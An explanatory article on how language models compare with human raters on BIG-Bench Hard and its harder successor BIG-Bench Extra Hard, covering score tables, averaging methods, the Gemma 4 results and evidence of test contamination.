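Researchers can report where a model falls in the whole range of human scores instead of choosing between the average and the best rater. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms, based on a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample suits questions about people in general, but a test of specialist work needs a sample of specialists, because outperforming 99% of the public at organic chemistry does not require much expertise.

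For matters of opinion, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* a measure called rater equivalence, which is the smallest number of people whose combined judgement does as well as the system being tested. They would score the system against one person at a time and average the results, instead of treating a majority vote as the truth. On the task about supportive remarks, this would reward a model for predicting what people think.

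Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every individual answer, which would let others calculate the average, best and worst scores and the majority vote. With such records for BIG-bench, anyone could count how many raters PaLM beat on each task. The average and best scores alone can't show whether PaLM trailed one exceptional person or most of the team.

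## How later models changed the picture

By the end of 2023, the best language models had passed the average human rater's overall score on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). By early 2025, the best models scored above 90%, and developers had largely stopped reporting BBH results. Growth in model size cannot explain this rise, though leaked test questions may explain some of it.

### From 83% to over 90%

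OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without reporting a BBH score. Google tested it through OpenAI's public interface that November and published the result in *Gemini* (2023), a report on Google's new models. The table combines Google's figures with those from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Developer | Parameters | BBH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | 70 billion | 51.2% |
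| GPT-3.5 (tested by Google) | OpenAI | not published | 66.6% |
| PaLM 2-L | Google | not published | 77.7% |
| GPT-4 (tested by Google) | OpenAI | not published | 83.1% |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | not published | 83.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 8 billion | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 81.6% |
| Llama 3 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 85.9% |

Suzgun's team, who compiled BBH, reported scores of 67.7% for the average rater and 94.4% for the best raters, so GPT-4 scored about 15 points above the average rater and 11 below the best. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reported in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the latest models scored above 90% on BBH.

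A model can match the best raters' overall score and still score below them on several tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, where the best rater got 25%, a model that gets every problem right scores 75 points higher. That lead adds more than three points to its average over 23 tasks, which can offset lower scores on other tasks.

By 2024 the top BBH scores were also too close together to rank models. Llama 3 405B scored 85.9%, plus or minus 0.8 points, and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B scored 85.4%, plus or minus 0.9. Kazemi and colleagues say BBH disappeared from developers' reports because it was saturated, meaning it no longer separated the best models.

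The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, used BBH as one of its six tests. It stopped taking new models in March 2025, after evaluating 4,576. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), the leaderboard's organisers considered the tests obsolete because they did not measure models' newer abilities to reason and to act as agents.

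### Why size alone cannot explain the rise

In 2022, the accuracy of Google's BIG-G models on multiple-choice tasks rose by about two points for each tenfold increase in parameters. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did not beat the average rater on any BBH task when answering directly, so its average could not have been above the raters' 68%. Llama 3 405B, a smaller model, scored 18 points above that. At the 2022 rate, an 18-point gain would take nine tenfold increases in parameters, or a model a billion times the size of PaLM.

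The effect of size varies, though, and the 2022 rate came from one model family and a different mix of tasks. Within the Llama 3 family, BBH scores rose much faster with size, by about 18 points per tenfold increase between the 8B and 70B models and about 6 between the 70B and 405B models. Size still mattered, but this faster rise makes the comparison with PaLM even harder to explain by size, because it implies that a smaller model should fall further behind.

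Developers also changed the prompting and increased the training data. Some of the gain over PaLM came from chain-of-thought prompting, which had already let PaLM beat the average rater on ten BBH tasks. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as Google used for PaLM. With about a ninth of the parameters, Llama 3 8B scored 13 points more than Llama 2, although differences in prompting may account for part of that gap.

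Many developers also trained their models on examples of people's instructions and good responses. This probably helped some models on BBH, but it was not essential, since the Llama 3 scores in the table come from models that had not yet had this training.

From late 2024, developers added training that rewards a model for reasoning at length before it answers. BBH was nearly saturated by then, so the effect is clearer on its successor.

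### A harder replacement

Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google, released BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) in February 2025. They replaced each BBH task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. BBH's word-sorting task, for instance, asks for ordinary alphabetical order, while the new one may use an alphabet in which "r" and "p" have swapped places. BBEH's questions are about six times as long on average, and one Gemini model's answers were about seven times as long.

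The researchers set the difficulty using two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model trained to reason. They tested both on each draft of a task and kept making the task harder, or replaced it, until both scored below 70%.

Making a task longer did not always make it harder. For the task on logical expressions, the researchers first tried much longer expressions, but a reference model still did well because it wrote each expression as a line of Python code and worked out the result. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

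This method tailors the test to the weaknesses of two models, and Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing those two with others may be unfair. The low scores in early 2025 were also partly due to the test's design, as they were for the original BIG-bench in 2022.

### Two averages for the same results

A plain average can hide a task on which a model fails completely. Kazemi and colleagues wanted to reward models that do reasonably well at everything, so their main measure is a harmonic mean, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. They add 1 to each accuracy because the formula can't handle zeros:

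adjusted harmonic mean = number of tasks / sum over tasks of [1 / (accuracy + 1)]

With two tasks, a model that scores 50% on both gets an overall score of 51, while a model that scores 100% on one and 0% on the other gets about 2. Both have a plain average of 50%.

| Model | Type | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | general | 6.0% | 22.3% |
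| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | general | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | reasoning | 6.8% | 34.9% |
| o3-mini (high) (OpenAI) | reasoning | 44.8% | 54.2% |

The best reasoning model scores more than four times as high as the best general model on the harmonic mean and just over twice as high on the plain average. DeepSeek R1 is well ahead of both general models on the plain average but behind Gemini 2.0 Flash on the harmonic mean.

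DeepSeek R1's low harmonic mean comes largely from two tasks on which it scored zero. If it had scored 10% on each, its harmonic mean would have risen from 6.8% to about 15%, and its plain average by less than one percentage point. Some very low scores may not reflect poor reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues checked cases in which models did worse than chance and found that most had run out of room for their output and produced meaningless text without giving an answer.

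### Where reasoning helped

The gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini varied enormously from task to task.

| BBEH task | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a very long list | 6.5% | 90.0% |
| Finding meeting times in several calendars | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Arithmetic with newly defined operations | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Judging causes | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0% | 16.0% |
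| Spotting sarcasm in Reddit replies | 38.5% | 24.0% |

The reasoning model made its large gains on tasks that a patient person could solve by following a procedure. It did no better on causal judgement and did worse on humour and sarcasm. The two models may also differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

The sarcasm scores understate how well models judge single pairs, because each question has three pairs of posts and replies and a model earns credit only if it judges all three correctly. If its judgements are independent, a model that scores 38.5% gets about 73% of single pairs right, and one that scores 24% gets about 62%. The answer key for humour and sarcasm is also open to dispute, as with some of the original BIG-bench tasks.

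### Gemma 4 and the return to size

Google's Gemma 4 models, which anyone can download, show how quickly scores on the new test rose. Google DeepMind's model card lists their BBEH scores without naming the type of average, but *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) labels the same figures "micro avg", meaning that every question counts equally. The scores are therefore comparable with the plain averages above, not the harmonic means. The report's score of 19.3% for the older Gemma 3 27B supports this, since Kazemi and colleagues found a plain average of 18.8% and a harmonic mean of 4.9% for that model.

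The table compares Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The scores for the two smaller Gemma 3 models come from Kazemi and colleagues. Unlike Gemma 3, Gemma 4 reasons before it answers.

| Gemma 4 model | Parameters | Gemma 4 score | Gemma 3 model of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion* | 21.9% | – |
| E4B | 4.5 billion* | 33.1% | 11.0% (4B) |
| 12B | 12 billion | 53.0% | 16.3% (12B) |
| 26B-A4B, sparse | 25.2 billion, 3.8 billion active | 64.8% | – |
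| 31B | 30.7 billion | 74.4% | 19.3% (27B) |

*Not counting large look-up tables that bring the totals to 5.1 and 8 billion.

At similar sizes, Gemma 4 models scored 22, 37 and 55 points higher than Gemma 3 models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH). The smallest Gemma 4 model did slightly better than Gemma 3 27B with about a tenth of the parameters. Google also changed the training data and the design between generations, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain. Users can turn reasoning off in Gemma 4, and a BBEH score in that mode would show how much it contributes.

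Size also made a much bigger difference in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 3. Scores rose about 8 points from the 4B to the 27B model in Gemma 3, and 41 points over a similar range, from E4B to 31B, in Gemma 4. A larger model may make better use of a long chain of reasoning because it is less likely to make a mistake at any one step. Scores also tend to change fastest in the middle of the scoring range, where most of the Gemma 4 models are.

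The sparse model scored almost twice as high as E4B, although it has fewer active parameters. The parameters that are inactive at any moment evidently still help on this test.

Gemma 4 31B beat the best reasoning model of February 2025 by 20 points, but it was not among the strongest models of 2026. In June it ranked 43rd on Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Published BBEH scores for the leading models are hard to find, but some of these models would probably score higher than Gemma. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) describes the best models' scores as "modest", which seems out of date even allowing for its use of the harmonic mean.

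BBEH follows a wider pattern. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, models now take only months to saturate tests that were meant to stay hard for years. But Kazemi and colleagues compare models only with random guessing and give no human scores, so we can't tell from Gemma 4's 74.4% whether it does better or worse than an average person.

### Whether models had seen the test

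High scores overstate progress if a model learned the questions or answers during training, a problem known as contamination. BIG-bench's organisers tried to prevent this by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the benchmark's files. Developers can search their training text for the string and remove any document that contains it.

Several developers evidently did not remove every such document. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog post, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of GPT-4 could reproduce the string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports the same of Google's Gemini 3.

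This does not prove that the models saw the answers, because people also quote the string in online discussions of benchmarks. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company filters by looking for the test questions themselves, according to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, so a blog post that quotes the string but no questions would pass. Orr's reply is reasonable, but outsiders can't check how well the filter catches reworded or translated questions, and also filtering for the string would be safer.

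The evidence of contamination is stronger for GPT-4. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023) disclosed in *GPT-4 Technical Report* that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data, so OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. "Canary Contamination in GPT-4" reports that the model recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks. None of the four is in BBH, and a task's code does not always include its answers, but some of the 83.1% that Google measured may still come from memorization.

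Meta tried to estimate how much contamination affected Llama 3's scores. It counted a test question as contaminated if enough of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also appeared in the training data. By this measure, 95% of BBH was contaminated. Meta then compared each model's score on the whole test with its score on the clean questions. The scores differed by 26 points for the 8B model, 36 for the 70B and 41 for the 405B.

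There are good reasons to doubt the estimate that the largest model would have scored only 45% without contamination, slightly less than the 70B model. Only about 300 of BBH's 6,511 questions counted as clean, and they may be harder than the rest. A long string of random brackets, for example, is unlikely to match anything on the web, whether or not the test has leaked. The researchers also chose the contamination cut-off that gave the largest significant difference, which pushes up the estimated gain from contamination. They warn that any such method can produce false alarms.

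*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found substantial overlap between BBH and two collections of training text, one of which was the Pile. Because the Pile dates from 2020, before BIG-bench came out, its overlap must come from common phrases or older material that the task authors reused, rather than from leaked copies of the finished test. The study also found that larger Llama models usually gained more from a given amount of contamination, so some of the rise in scores with size could reflect better memory.

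A little training on text related to a test can raise a model's score. Gemini Ultra had an accuracy of 88% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. After Google trained it for a hundred extra steps on web pages related to the test, its accuracy reached 96%, with fewer examples in the prompt.

Models also improved on new questions, which is the best argument against attributing their gains to contamination. Google stopped collecting Gemma 4's main training text in January 2025, a month before BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) came out, and filtered benchmark questions out of it. Some BBEH tasks reuse older public data, and later stages of training may have used newer text. But leaked answers are unlikely to explain a rise from 19% to 74% across 23 tasks.

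### What a BBH score measures

BBH also had flaws that made high scores easier to get. Kazemi and colleagues point out that eight of its 23 tasks offer only two options, and that some questions have shortcuts. One task asks which shape a piece of code draws, and the answer is always "triangle" when the code has three line commands. A model can learn that rule without working out the shape.

Guessing inflates high scores much less than low ones. Random guessing would score about 25% on BBH, based on the numbers of options that Kearns lists and counting the four free-response tasks as zero. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, a score of 35% becomes 13, while a score of 90% becomes 87. Shortcuts are a more serious problem for high scores, because a model can use them to get every question of a certain kind right.

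Kearns, whose thesis appeared online in February 2026, asked what ability BBH scores reflect. He took the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 of the tasks and used factor analysis, a method from psychology that looks for a few underlying traits behind many test scores. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which appeared to reflect mostly the number of parameters rather than general intelligence. When Kearns included size as a separate cause, that factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

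A BBH score on that leaderboard was thus partly an indirect measure of size. The finding may not apply to the scores developers published. The leaderboard took as the answer the option letter to which a model assigned the highest probability, so models could not write out their reasoning, and the set of models did not include closed ones such as GPT-4.

BBH contains only 23 of BIG-bench's 204 tasks. Nobody appears to have run a recent model on all 204 and published a comparison with the original raters' scores, so we don't know on how many of the other 181 tasks the best human rater still scores higher.
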